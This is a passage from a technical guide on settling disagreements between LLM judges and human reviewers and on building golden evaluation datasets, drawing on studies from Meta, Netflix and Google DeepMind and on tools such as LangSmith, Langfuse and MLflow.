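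| No single answer is right | The cancellation went through. The customer had mentioned a death in the family, and experts differ on whether the reply was considerate enough. | The split of expert opinion | The team keeps the split and decides how to count it. |

The original labels conflict in the same way in all five cases, so the team can't tell from the labels alone what to repair. An adjudicator who can choose only pass or fail would have to record a lost log or an unclear rule as someone's mistake. The reviewer in *JEV-as-a-Judge* could leave disputes undecided, and did so for 18 of 98.

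Disagreement caused by an ambiguous rule can look very much like a real difference of opinion. To tell them apart, the team can rewrite the rule and give the item to reviewers who haven't seen it. If these reviewers agree, the wording was probably at fault. Written reasons also help show whether two reviewers understood the rule differently or weighed the same facts differently. Goldfarb and colleagues put a space for reasons beside every rating in their news evaluations. After revising the labelling rules, they froze them and changed only the judge to make it fit the labels.

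### Should reviewers see the judge's verdict?

A blind reviewer labels the item without seeing the judge's verdict. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, used this design to compare two judges. DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 graded 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One author labelled those 252 and another 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing either verdict or knowing which model had written each response. The author agreed with DeepSeek on about three-fifths of the disputed responses. When the two groups were weighted by their frequency, DeepSeek's verdicts matched the author's labels 91.4% of the time and Claude's matched 90.0%.

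Those percentages imply that the author contradicted both judges on about 150 of the 2,748 responses on which they agreed, or 5% to 6%. A reviewer who had seen the judges agree might have accepted their verdict in many of those cases.

In an open design, the reviewer sees the judge's verdict and says whether it is right. For *CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark that tests inference across privacy-protected records, two researchers each reviewed 750 outputs and recorded whether they agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdict. Kappa was 0.91. The judge had a reference answer to compare against, so it may well have been that accurate. But seeing its verdicts could also have swayed the reviewers, and an open design provides no way to separate the two effects.

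An LLM's suggestions can have a very large influence on human labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, using a list of 20 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. Three others saw GPT-4's suggestions, each in a different format: plain text, text marked as coming from AI, or highlighted options in the form.

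| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| Share that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| Seconds per excerpt | 54 | 66 to 79 |

One theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19. Assisted annotators did no worse on simple comprehension checks, so carelessness doesn't explain the shift. They also felt more confident. The suggestions didn't save time, although the assisted groups answered an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

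The models in the experiment also scored higher against labels they had influenced. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had read its suggestions as plain text. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its suggestions. GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons, so its higher score came entirely from the change in the human labels.

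The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues shows that agreement between reviewers is weak evidence of accuracy when they have all seen the same suggestion. It can't establish that the assisted labels were worse, because the task was subjective and had no agreed correct answers. The reviewers were also crowd-workers, and experts might resist suggestions better.

### Evidence without the verdict

Showing reviewers the judge's evidence without its verdict can help them while swaying them less. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, each marked accurate or inaccurate by trained fact-checkers. An AI rater built on Gemini 1.5 Pro searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower.

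The researchers divided recruits from the public into ten groups of about 70. One group checked sentences unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. These are the results for three of the groups on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

| What people saw | Accuracy overall | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
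| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Those plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is calculated from the other two in its row. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right and misled them badly when it was wrong. Search results and quotations alone also helped when the AI was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. If the effects were the same at other levels of AI accuracy, adding the reasoning and verdict would help overall only when the AI was right on more than about 74% of the items sent to people. Its accuracy on low-confidence items is often lower than that.

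Offering a bonus for accuracy did not reduce people's reliance on the AI's verdict. In a later round, after the same pool of people had gained more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence lowered accuracy on the low-confidence sentences. A display that suits new reviewers may need to change as they improve.

The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the whole dataset. Using majority votes from unaided people on the 280 low-confidence sentences raised accuracy to 89.3%, and using votes from people who saw the quotations raised it to 91.3%. Practice may account for part of the increase from 89.3% to 91.3%, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind also chose the 0.62 threshold on the same data, so the combined results may look better than they should.

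A follow-up led by Rishub Jain, one of the same researchers, had less encouraging results. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose 17.4 points where the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the model was wrong. People also tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was correct. The researchers interpret this as over-reliance, but it is milder than in the Google DeepMind experiment, since people did no worse than they had without help.

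Members of the public working unaided scored 28.4% on the questions GPT-5-mini was least sure about, which was worse than the model did. This is a more basic problem for escalation to people. Many of the questions needed specialist knowledge, so a team with similar material would need expert reviewers.

### The case for showing the reasoning as well

An adjudicator who never sees the judge's reasoning can correct a label but often can't tell what went wrong. In the case of the cancelled order, judge B's explanation shows that it treated the parcel as shipped. Showing the reasoning may also alert the adjudicator to a contradiction between two distant messages that a human reader missed.

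Judges' explanations can be misleading, though, because a judge may write one to fit a verdict it reached for other reasons. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes tests that give a judge a cue unrelated to the text's quality and check whether its verdict and explanation both shift to match the cue. As a remedy, the paper proposes having the judge commit to its evidence before it scores or ranks anything.

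A team can keep most of the benefit of the judge's reasoning by showing reviewers the judge's output only after they record a label and a reason. Reviewers may then revise the label, and the software stores both versions. The team can use the first labels to measure the judge and the revised ones to investigate its errors. If reviewers often change their labels, the team can ask an expert to do a blind check of whether the changes were improvements.

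### Meta's two-stage review

At Meta, one person does the blind review and another does the open review. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how the company evaluates AI agents that answer customers for businesses. Separate judges check each conversation for particular problems, such as invented facts or skipped procedures, and fixed logical rules combine their verdicts. The system distinguishes model-capability gaps, where the agent could have handled the request but didn't, from knowledge-coverage gaps, where the business never supplied the necessary information.

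Review of a sampled conversation works as follows:

1. The judge and a first reviewer label the conversation independently. If they agree, that label is final.
2. If they disagree, the conversation goes to a second reviewer, chosen for quality, who sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and makes the final decision.
3. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a smaller group of experts can override them.
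4. The team uses the settled disagreements to correct reviewers, revise the guidelines or improve the judge.

The team also refreshes a tiered golden set with adjudicated cases, and uses the set to test reviewers and assign them work. It places some of the items in reviewers' normal queues without telling them. Testing reviewers every two weeks led to more than 70 reassignments. After investigations into falling quality, the labels caught 80% of failed conversations on one product, up from 58%, and 81% of knowledge gaps on another, up from 24%. The team tests each new version of the judge on a separate static set aligned with expert judgment.

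If the judge and the first reviewer make the same mistake, the wrong label becomes final immediately. The audits therefore need to include conversations on which the two agreed.

### Net detection rate

Luo and Gao measure the quality of labels by the net detection rate, which medical statisticians know as Youden's J:

net detection rate = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

A value of 1 means perfect detection, and 0 means the labels give no information about the truth. The support company's judge A scores 0.989 − 0.90, or about 0.09, and judge B scores 0.978 − 0.40, or about 0.58. The result is the same whether "positive" means a pass or a failure.

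If a judge's two error rates stay constant, the change in its pass rate equals the real change in the share of good answers multiplied by the net detection rate. If that share fell from 90% to 80%, judge A's pass rate would drop by less than one percentage point and judge B's by nearly six.

Auditors compared Meta's judge with independently reviewed labels of live conversations:

| Kind of failure | Judge, initial audit | Judge, second audit | Judge, third audit | Judge, last reported audit | People working with the judge, last reported audit |
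|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-capability gaps | −0.022 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.550 | 0.611 |
| Knowledge-coverage gaps | 0.299 | 0.45 | 0.518 | 0.686 | 0.553 |

The judges had been in production for over a year before the first audit, and their parts had looked acceptable when measured separately. But their combined verdicts on model-capability gaps were no better than chance. A team that tests only its individual judges could easily miss this kind of failure.

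A separate comparison asked how well judges, people and the combined process identified conversations in which the agent had completed the customer's task:

| Agent and labeller | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, judge alone | 66.7% | 53.8% | 75.6% |
| Agent A, people alone | 51.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% |
| Agent A, combined | 71.4% | 76.9% | 82.1% |
| Agent B, judge alone | 55.8% | 68.6% | 75.0% |
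| Agent B, people alone | 56.1% | 51.4% | 75.0% |
| Agent B, combined | 67.6% | 71.4% | 81.7% |

The combined process scored highest on every measure, but the paper gives no confidence intervals. The percentages for agent A are exactly what a sample of 78 conversations would produce. If the sample was that small, the combined process labelled only five more conversations correctly than the judge alone.

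Luo and Gao also tracked one agent in one locale continuously for four and a half months. The judge's net detection rate for model-capability gaps rose by 0.55, while the human reviewers' rates rose by 0.11 to 0.16 across four measures. Both then levelled off for ten weeks, though the judge lost about two-fifths of the smaller gain it had made on knowledge coverage. After that, the reviewers' labels matched the auditors' on every measure. Luo and Gao treat human accuracy from that point as unmeasurable, not perfect. An audit can detect reviewers' errors only if the auditors reach their own conclusions, and the labels would also match if the auditors had begun to confirm the ones they were given.

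The study is observational, and Meta changed its guidelines, judges, reviewer training and audit samples during the same months, so the study can't show which change produced the improvement. It also didn't test the two-stage review separately. The second reviewer sees the judge's verdict and reasoning, which misled people in the Google DeepMind experiment, but also sees a human label that contradicts the verdict. A team could test this step by hiding the judge's reasoning in a random half of its disputes and having experts label both halves blind. With 400 disputes in each half, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in accuracy.

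### Items on which experts still differ

Some disputes remain unresolved even with a clear rule, complete evidence and a careful adjudicator. The team can then assign a single label anyway, record how the experts split, or mark the item as undetermined.

Forcing a label loses information that more forced labels can't recover. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, distinguish between the label a reviewer picks and the set of labels that the reviewer would accept as reasonable. Suppose ten reviewers label two replies:

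| | What reviewers think | Forced labels | Share who would accept "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | Five accept only a pass, and five accept only a fail | 5 pass, 5 fail | 50% |
| Reply 2 | All ten accept either label, and they happen to pick evenly | 5 pass, 5 fail | 100% |

The two replies get identical forced labels, even though reviewers are deeply divided on the first and fully agree on the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model, forced labels can reveal the set of labels each reviewer finds reasonable only if the options always make clear which one to choose. For a pass/fail task, this means adding a third option and telling reviewers to use it whenever both labels are reasonable.

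Where that isn't possible, they recommend asking reviewers to mark every label they would accept and asking the judge to do the same over repeated runs. Suppose 80% of reviewers would accept a pass and 50% would accept a fail, while the judge accepts a pass in 90% of its runs and a fail in 20%. The judge's squared error on the item is then 0.1² + 0.3², or 0.10. Averaging this error over all items gives a score for comparing judges.

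The method a team uses can change which judge it selects. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models from 2024 or earlier, the judge that looked best on forced labels sometimes performed up to 30% worse in use than the judge chosen by the new score. On a toxicity task, the best judge ranked second to last on forced labels.

These results depend on an assumption about how often someone who chose one label would also have accepted the other. Guerdan and colleagues simulated this rate because the datasets contained only forced human labels. When the rate was below about 20% to 30%, a standard comparison of the forced-label distributions did nearly as well as the new score. A team can measure the rate on its own data. In the simulations, about 100 items with both kinds of label were enough to get most of the benefit.

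It takes more reviewers to record a split of opinion than to settle an ordinary dispute. If experts are evenly divided on an item, three reviewers will still all agree a quarter of the time. If four in five experts would pass it, three reviewers will all agree only about half the time. A two-to-one vote is therefore weak evidence of how divided experts are.

Extra labels are most useful where the team doesn't yet know how opinions divide. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates disagreement among experts from the judge's uncertainty about how they split. It uses existing labels to estimate how reliable the judge's predicted split is for each item. On ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, choosing items by uncertainty about the split made better use of the labelling budget than choosing by the judge's total uncertainty. A simpler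 rule based on counts did just as well, so a team can try that first.

An "undetermined" label takes less work and is often sufficient, but it should not cover both a lost log and a real disagreement among experts, because someone may find the log later, while more searching won't settle the disagreement. The company can report two pass rates, one counting undetermined answers as passes and the other counting them as failures. If 40 of the week's 10,000 answers are undetermined, the two rates differ by only 0.4 percentage points.

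Sometimes the company needs a single answer, for example to decide whether to block a reply. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that forcing a judge to decide contested cases hands a value judgment to the model and makes the result appear to follow from the rules. Forcing a decision also cuts short the discussion of borderline cases through which researchers improve their categories. The company can avoid much of this by keeping the experts' original labels and setting its own policy for contested cases, such as blocking a reply if a fifth of experts would consider it unsafe.

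### How many items need two reviewers?

To tell how reliable its reviewers are, a team needs two people to label some of the same items. If the support company has two people label 5% of its 800 weekly disputes, it gets 40 pairs of labels a week, compared with 200 at 25%.

Suppose the two reviewers disagree on 27% of the pairs, the rate in *CulturalRiddles* that implied an error rate of about 16% for each reviewer. The uncertainty around that estimate carries over to the company's confidence threshold for human review:

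| Disputes read twice | 95% range for disagreement | Implied reviewer error rate | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13% to 41% | 7% to 29% | 0.61 to 0.83 |
| 200 | 21% to 33% | 12% to 21% | 0.69 to 0.78 |

The company would hardly know where to set its threshold with only 40 pairs. Having 200 would give it a usable range, but the second readings would take up all the time left for random audits. It could instead spread the work over four weeks, double-reading 50 disputes a week, as long as the rules and reviewers stay the same.

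The same shortage of double readings can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), an AI-written summary of a paper with that title, reports that when pairs of human labellers share only 5% of items, teams make the wrong decision about deploying a judge 25% of the time and fail to pick the best of ten judges 65% of the time. It recommends an overlap of about 25% for judges that are not borderline, concentrated in the most informative groups of items, which can halve the number of good judges rejected by mistake. The summary doesn't describe the conditions behind these figures, so the 25% overlap is a rough starting point.

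The support company would learn the most from second readings of disputed answers, because reviewers rarely differ on the rest. It should also get a second reading of any answer it plans to add to the golden dataset, where a wrong label would affect every later test.

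## Which settled cases belong in a golden dataset

The support company's reviewers can settle up to 800 disputes a week, and its golden dataset has 1,000 answers. If the company added every settled dispute, they could outnumber the original answers within two weeks. Whether that would improve the dataset depends on what the company uses it for.

### Four jobs for a golden dataset

Teams use golden datasets to estimate live quality, to catch regressions (faults that appear or return after a change), to tune judges and to test human raters. Each job needs a different mix of items:

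| Job | Items it needs | Use of settled disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate live quality | A random sample of traffic, or items with known inclusion probabilities | Only in proportion to traffic, or with weights |
| Catch regressions | Past failures, and cases where a mistake would be costly | Good, especially where the assistant was at fault |
| Tune a judge | Plenty of both passes and fails, borderline cases, written reasons | Very good |
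| Test human raters | Items with secure labels that the raters haven't seen | Good if other experts would accept the decision |

A dataset full of disputed answers can give absurd estimates of live quality. Judge B passes 97.8% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, and the company uses these rates to correct B's reported pass rate. On the 800 disputed answers alone, B passes 90 of the 280 good ones and 10 of the 520 bad ones, or 32% and 2%. If the company used those rates to correct B's reported pass rate of 92%, it would estimate that 298% of the assistant's answers were good.

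Regression tests don't need to resemble traffic. The developers of MLflow, an open-source platform for building and testing AI applications, recommend adding a test each time an agent misbehaves, so that the same fault can't return unnoticed. The pass rate on these tests doesn't estimate quality, since each case was included only because an earlier version failed it.

The team also has to decide what to store for each case. To test a judge, it keeps the assistant's old answer and its label. A new version of the assistant will write a different answer, so testing it requires the customer's question and a statement of what a good answer must contain. The headset case from the company's first week can be used for both tests. Judges should fail the old reply, and any new reply must tell the customer that her right to return the headset depends on the defect.

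Items used to test raters, such as those Meta hides in its reviewers' queues, need the most reliable labels. If four in five experts would pass a reply, a test that treats "pass" as the only correct label will mark a fifth of experts wrong for holding a reasonable opinion.

### Tuning on some items and testing on others

Tuning a judge usually means rewriting its instructions or adding examples to its prompt. Its score on the items that guided those changes then overstates its accuracy, most clearly when the judge has seen the answers. LangSmith, a testing platform from LangChain, can automatically insert human corrections into a judge's prompt as examples. If one of those items appears in a test, the judge can copy the label.

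Luck also inflates scores when a developer tests many prompts and keeps the best. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a judge's prompt on the same 100 items, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 87%. Versions of one prompt tend to make the same errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the developer can't tell how much smaller from those 100 items.

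A guide from Langfuse, another testing platform, illustrates the problem. A judge decides whether each of 35 support conversations was escalated to a human, and it agrees with the human label on 34. In the other conversation, the customer declines a transfer but plans to email the CEO. This counts as an escalation under one rule in the judge's instructions but not under another. The guide suggests resolving the conflict and rerunning the judge on the dataset. That is a sensible way to repair the instructions, but a second run on the same conversations can't show whether the new wording works for other customers. The judge's original score was also uncertain. It caught 13 of the 14 escalations, and with so few cases, the 95% interval for the share it catches runs from 66% to almost 100%.

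LangChain describes a similar loop for its Align Evals feature, in which developers test each new prompt against the same "golden set". *LLM-Judge ↔ Human Alignment*, part of the documentation for the open-source annotation tool Potato, calls this the standard workflow. A team can use the golden set to find a judge's errors, but should measure the revised prompt on other items.

Langfuse (2025) recommends that in a separate article, with a development set for refining the judge and a test set for checking it. skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator*, a set of instructions for coding agents, puts 10% to 20% of the labelled items in a training part, 40% to 45% in a development part and the rest in a test part, which the developer uses only once, at the end. TruLens' *From Judge Scores to Evidence* (2026) applies the same principle to a judge of summaries, revising the rubric using development data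 and then comparing the old and new versions on held-out data.

The skills.sh instructions call for about 100 items, half of them failures, which leaves about 20 failures for the final test. If the judge catches 18 of those 20, the 95% confidence interval for the share of failures it catches is 68% to 99%. A team relying on a judge for important decisions needs a larger test set.

Similar items should stay together when a team divides its data into development and test sets. If some of the 50 questions about opened headphones are in the development set and the rest are in the test set, a rule written for the development questions will also fix the test questions, and the judge will seem to generalise better than it does. Once developers have read the errors on a test set and changed the judge in response, that set has become a development set, and they need new items for the next test.

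### How added disputes change a judge's score

Suppose a judge is right on 900 of 1,000 random items. The company adds 200 settled disputes, and the judge is right on 100 of them:

| Items | Number | Judge right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Settled disputes | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All items | 1,200 | 1,000 | 83.3% |

The judge's score falls from 90% to 83.3% although the judge has not changed. The new mix of items can also hide an improvement. If the company then revised the judge so that it got 920 of the random items and 110 of the disputes right, its score would be 85.8%, still below the original 90%.

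Adding disputes also exaggerates the difference between the judges that produced them. When judges A and B agree on a pass/fail verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the disputes. In the company's traffic, A is right on a quarter of the disputes and B on three-quarters. Adding 200 disputes in those proportions would lower A's score from 90% to 79.2% and B's from 94% to 90.8%, widening the gap from 4 points to almost 12.

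A new judge has an unfair advantage on items chosen because judges A and B disagreed. One of the two is wrong on every item, so their scores average exactly 50%, however good they are. The new judge's score has no such limit, and it could outscore both simply because its own errors played no part in choosing the items.

The easiest remedy is to report the scores separately, as 90% on random items and 50% on disputes. The company can then add disputes without affecting the first score, but it has no combined score that uses all 1,200 items.

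Weighting provides one. About 8% of the company's traffic is disputed, so the 1,000 random items should already include about 80 disputes. Suppose the judge is right on 40 of those 80 and on 860 of the other 920. With the added items, it is right on 140 of 280 disputes. The weighted score is

0.92 × (860/920) + 0.08 × (140/280) = 0.86 + 0.04 = 90%.

Giving the original 1,000 items a weight of 0.92 and the 200 additions a weight of 0.08 would count disputes twice and produce an incorrect score of 86.8%. Weighting also requires the added disputes to be a random sample of all disputes. The 200 additions improve precision only slightly, lowering the standard error of the weighted score from 0.87 to 0.79 points.

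A random core with a supplement of hard cases works best for most teams. The core matches the mix of live traffic and is used to calculate the headline score. The supplement is for regression tests and tuning, so developers can choose its items by hand, remove near-duplicates and add as many failures as they like. They should leave near-duplicates in the core, because a question that many customers ask should affect the headline score more than one asked only once.

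The company can build the core from cases its reviewers already read. In the later week, they read 300 of 9,200 agreed verdicts, or about 3.3%. The same share of the 800 disputes is 26, so adding the 300 agreed verdicts and 26 randomly chosen disputes to the core preserves the mix of traffic. The other settled disputes are candidates for the supplement.

### Netflix's judge lifecycle

Netflix refreshes its golden dataset with a planned sample of new items rather than just disputes. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe how the company evaluates the short texts that tell members why it recommends a title, for instance because its tone is similar to a film they have watched. During the experiments, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week, and three judges each checked them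 against one pass/fail criterion. Netflix keeps the criteria confidential.

The golden dataset started with about 900 items from three sources. Writing experts made up examples of known failure types, a language model generated borderline cases, and the rest came from the explanation system itself. Human raters labelled the items and wrote a reason for every fail. About 54% of the items failed, a far higher share than in the system's normal output.

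The near-even split gives the team enough bad explanations to measure what share its judges catch. If 5% of normal explanations were bad, a random sample of 900 would contain about 45 bad ones, compared with about 486 in Netflix's dataset. For a judge that catches 90% of bad explanations, the standard error of the measured catch rate would be 4.5 percentage points with 45 examples and 1.4 with 486.

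But other measures become misleading. Suppose the judge also rejects 5% of good explanations. About 95% of its rejections would be correct on the golden dataset, but only 49% on traffic with a 5% failure rate. Kong and colleagues therefore warn that their scores are not defect rates for live traffic. Even the share of failures caught may differ on live traffic, because the experts' examples and the borderline cases may be harder or easier to judge than ordinary failures.

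Netflix tunes its judges with the raters' reasons as well as their labels. When the judge and the rater both rejected an explanation, one language model compares their reasons. Another rewrites the rubric to correct verdicts that were wrong or were right for the wrong reason. The procedure keeps the version that scores best on validation items, with catching bad explanations weighted three times as heavily as passing good ones.

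Kong and colleagues compared this method with one that used only the labels, testing both on held-out items across eight random splits of the data. On two criteria, the judge caught more failures when the method used the reasons, though on one of them it also rejected more good explanations. On the third, the original rubric had little room for improvement, and the two methods did equally well. A team that saves only the adjudicator's label loses information that could improve its judge.

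In the live system, an explanation that fails any criterion goes back to the writing model with the judge's reason, for up to three retries. If it still fails, the system drops it. A weekly cycle then checks the judges and refreshes the dataset:

1. The team draws about 300 explanations from three groups: those that members saw without revision, those that members saw after revision, and those that the system dropped. It favours newer titles, where it expects problems first, and keeps the sampling plan fixed so that it can compare weeks.
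2. At least three raters label each explanation, and the majority label becomes the reference.
3. The team scores the judge and each rater against those reference labels.
4. The new items join the pool for training and validation. The team subsamples them to keep the balance between passes and fails.
5. If the judge does too badly, Netflix tunes the rubric again on the enlarged pool. A person must approve the new rubric before it goes live, and the old one remains available for rollback.

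Each new item can thus test the current judge before it helps tune a later one. This solves the problem of overused test items but requires at least 900 ratings a week.

The drift test requires, for every measure M,

M(judge) ≥ mean of the raters' M − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' M.

Suppose three raters catch 90%, 89% and 88% of the failures in one week. Their mean is 89% and the standard deviation is one point, so the judge must catch at least 87%. If the raters catch 95%, 90% and 82%, the mean is still 89%, but the standard deviation is 6.6 points and the judge has to catch only 76%.

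Kong and colleagues intended the standard to loosen when a week's items are hard for people too. But it also loosens when one rater is careless, and a standard deviation from only three raters is very uncertain. Each rater's own vote counts towards the majority label, while the judge has no vote, which raises the raters' scores and makes the test stricter for the judge. Teams that copy this test should also set a minimum score, so that a poor judge can't pass just because the human ratings were poor.

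The team applied the test to the whole sample and separately to new titles. The judge passed on every measure throughout a five-week trial with tens of millions of members, so Netflix never had to retune it. That is good evidence that the judge was stable for five weeks, but the automatic response to drift remains untested on real drift.

Netflix samples explanations for review whether or not its judges disagree. Raters can find failures the judge missed by reading explanations that members saw without revision, and good explanations it rejected by reading the dropped ones. The weekly review also found explanations that met every criterion but were confusing, and comparisons between stand-up specials that had similar tags but were culturally very different. The experts could then revise the guidelines that raters and judges share.

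The pool Netflix uses for tuning still can't be used to estimate live quality, because it balances passes and failures evenly. If 30 of a week's 300 explanations fail, it keeps only 30 of the 270 that pass. A team that wants both a good tuning set and an estimate of live defects should save the full weekly sample and record each group's share of traffic before it subsamples.

### Removing the items a model disputes

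A team can also bias a golden dataset by removing items, for example by having an LLM check the labels and deleting every item on which it disagrees. Tang and Qu (2026) tested the effect of this on minimal pairs in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, and a language model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

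Tang and Qu used 348 English sentence pairs and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12 to 21 people. Three LLMs checked the labels in several ways. In the main test, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated every sentence separately and flagged a pair if the sentence labeled acceptable didn't get the higher rating. Tang and Qu then tested ten open language models with and without the flagged pairs.

Among pairs whose labels most people supported, the models were 18.9 points less accurate on flagged pairs than on the others. Deleting all the flagged pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random had no effect. Gemini flagged 426 pairs in the French data, but people supported the label on 341 of them. It did not flag 27 of the 112 French pairs whose labels lacked majority support.

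The sentences in one French pair are identical except that one uses *copinages* and the other uses the English loanword *plugs*. Eleven of twelve native speakers preferred *copinages*, but eight of the ten models preferred *plugs*. Tang and Qu tried seven combinations of LLM and checking method, and six flagged the pair. Used as filters, those six would have deleted a valid item that exposed a weakness in the models.

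When the LLMs had to choose the better sentence in the English pairs, they matched the majority of people 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. This high agreement concealed that they caught only 9% to 20% of the labels that people rejected, while a single person caught 47%.

Ordinary difficulty explains part of the effect, since pairs flagged by one person were also 13.7 points harder for the models. LLM filtering made the French benchmark 3.4 points easier than human filtering did, but the average score on the English benchmark was the same with either filter. In a later test on Dutch sentences, LLM filtering again raised scores more than random deletion did, by 1.6 points, and again matched human filtering. The evidence that LLM filtering makes these benchmarks easier is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is worse than human filtering.

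The models' ranking hardly changed, so the main damage is to absolute scores. The ten models had at most nine billion parameters, and the size of the effect may differ for stronger ones. Tang and Qu advise sending flagged pairs to people instead of deleting them. Likewise, if a judge contradicts an adjudicated label at the support company, a second reviewer should look at the case before anyone removes it. The company should also report how many cases it left out because reviewers couldn't settle them, since these are often harder than the ones it kept.

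### What to record with each item

An item may change jobs, and a later reviewer may question its label. The record should therefore include enough information to check the decision and to work out how the item entered the dataset. For the headset case, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The full exchange, without personal details | Judges can grade exactly the same text again |
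| Evidence | The returns policy as it stood that day | A later reviewer can check the label even if the policy has changed |
| Rubric version | Grading rules, version 7 | The team can find the labels that a rule change affects |
| All verdicts | Judge A passed and judge B failed, with each judge's model, prompt version and confidence | The team can see which judges' errors influenced the selection |
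| Reviewer decisions | Fail, pass, then fail from the senior reviewer | The team can estimate how often reviewers disagree |
| Reason | The reply omitted the condition about defects | Developers can tune the judge on the reason as well as the label |
| Trigger | The judges disagreed | The team can score disputes separately |
| Inclusion probability | 1 | The team can weight the item correctly |
| Date | Dates of the answer and the decision | The team can compare periods |

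A further field should state whether the item is for tuning or testing.

The inclusion probability has to cover every step of the selection. It is 1 for the headset case because reviewers read all of that week's disputes and the company's rule was to add all of them to the dataset. If the company had added only a random quarter, each would have a probability of 0.25. An answer from the later audit of agreed verdicts would have a probability of 300/9,200, or 0.033. If a developer chose a case by hand, its probability is unknown, and the company should note this in the record and keep the case out of any weighted score.

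### Review queues and datasets in three tools

LangSmith, Langfuse and MLflow all provide queues for human review and datasets for later tests. Their official documentation describes these functions:

| | LangSmith | Langfuse | MLflow, open-source edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending items to review | By hand or by automatic rules | By hand or through an API | By hand or with code |
| Finishing a review | A set number of reviewers, or all assigned reviewers, must finish | A user marks the item complete | The first reviewer to finish clears the item from the queue for everyone |
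| Adding to a dataset | The reviewer can correct the item and click "Add to Dataset" | A user adds the logged interaction and an expected output | A user copies the expected answer from the logged interaction into a dataset |
| Versions | A new timestamped version at every change | A new timestamped version at every change | A hash of the contents, and optional tags |

LangChain's *Use annotation queues* explains that reviewers in LangSmith cannot see each other's feedback but can see each other's comments. They can therefore judge items independently as long as they keep their opinions out of the comments. An item leaves the queue when enough reviewers have finished it, whether or not they agree, so the team has to find and resolve disagreements itself, for instance by sending those items to a second queue for senior reviewers.

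LangSmith's automatic rules combine a filter with a sampling rate. LangChain gives the example of sending all interactions with negative feedback to review. If the support company used that rule along with a random 10% sample of all answers, an answer with negative feedback would have an inclusion probability of 1 and any other answer 0.1. The company should save each answer's probability in its metadata, because it might not be able to reconstruct the weights if the rules later change.

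LangChain's *Manage datasets* shows how to name a version, divide a dataset into parts and run a test on a chosen part or version. These functions are enough to maintain a random core, a supplement and a held-out test set. Users still have to decide what belongs in each and keep the test items out of the judge's prompt.

Langfuse lets reviewers score an interaction, add comments and supply a corrected output, according to its *Annotation Queues*. It can also measure agreement between LLM judges and people. Langfuse suggests sending their disagreements to a queue but leaves the user to resolve them.

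Each dataset item in Langfuse can have an input, an expected output, metadata and a link to the original interaction. Langfuse's *Datasets* describes an optional format check that rejects incomplete items. It covers only the input and expected output, so it does not detect a missing trigger or inclusion probability in the metadata. Users can rerun tests on old versions of the items. In the changelog entry that introduced this feature, Marlies (2025) gives the example of correcting a wrong expected output, with the earlier and later experiments each tied to their own version.

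MLflow's queues are newer and still experimental. The first reviewer to finish an item clears it for everyone in the queue, so a team that wants two readings must assign the item to two people's personal queues or set up a second shared queue. According to MLflow's *Review Queues*, an edited answer also replaces the reviewer's earlier one. If a reviewer labels an item blind and then changes the label after seeing the judge's reasoning, the first label is lost. Using a separate question for each stage would preserve both labels.

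MLflow's datasets can also alter a random sample. MLflow's *Evaluation Dataset Concepts* explains that the software merges records with identical inputs. If 30 customers ask "Where is my order?" and the input contains only the question, the dataset will have one record instead of 30. MLflow can also merge two different replies to the same question, even if one passed and the other failed. For a judge's test set, the company should include the reply and a conversation number in the input.

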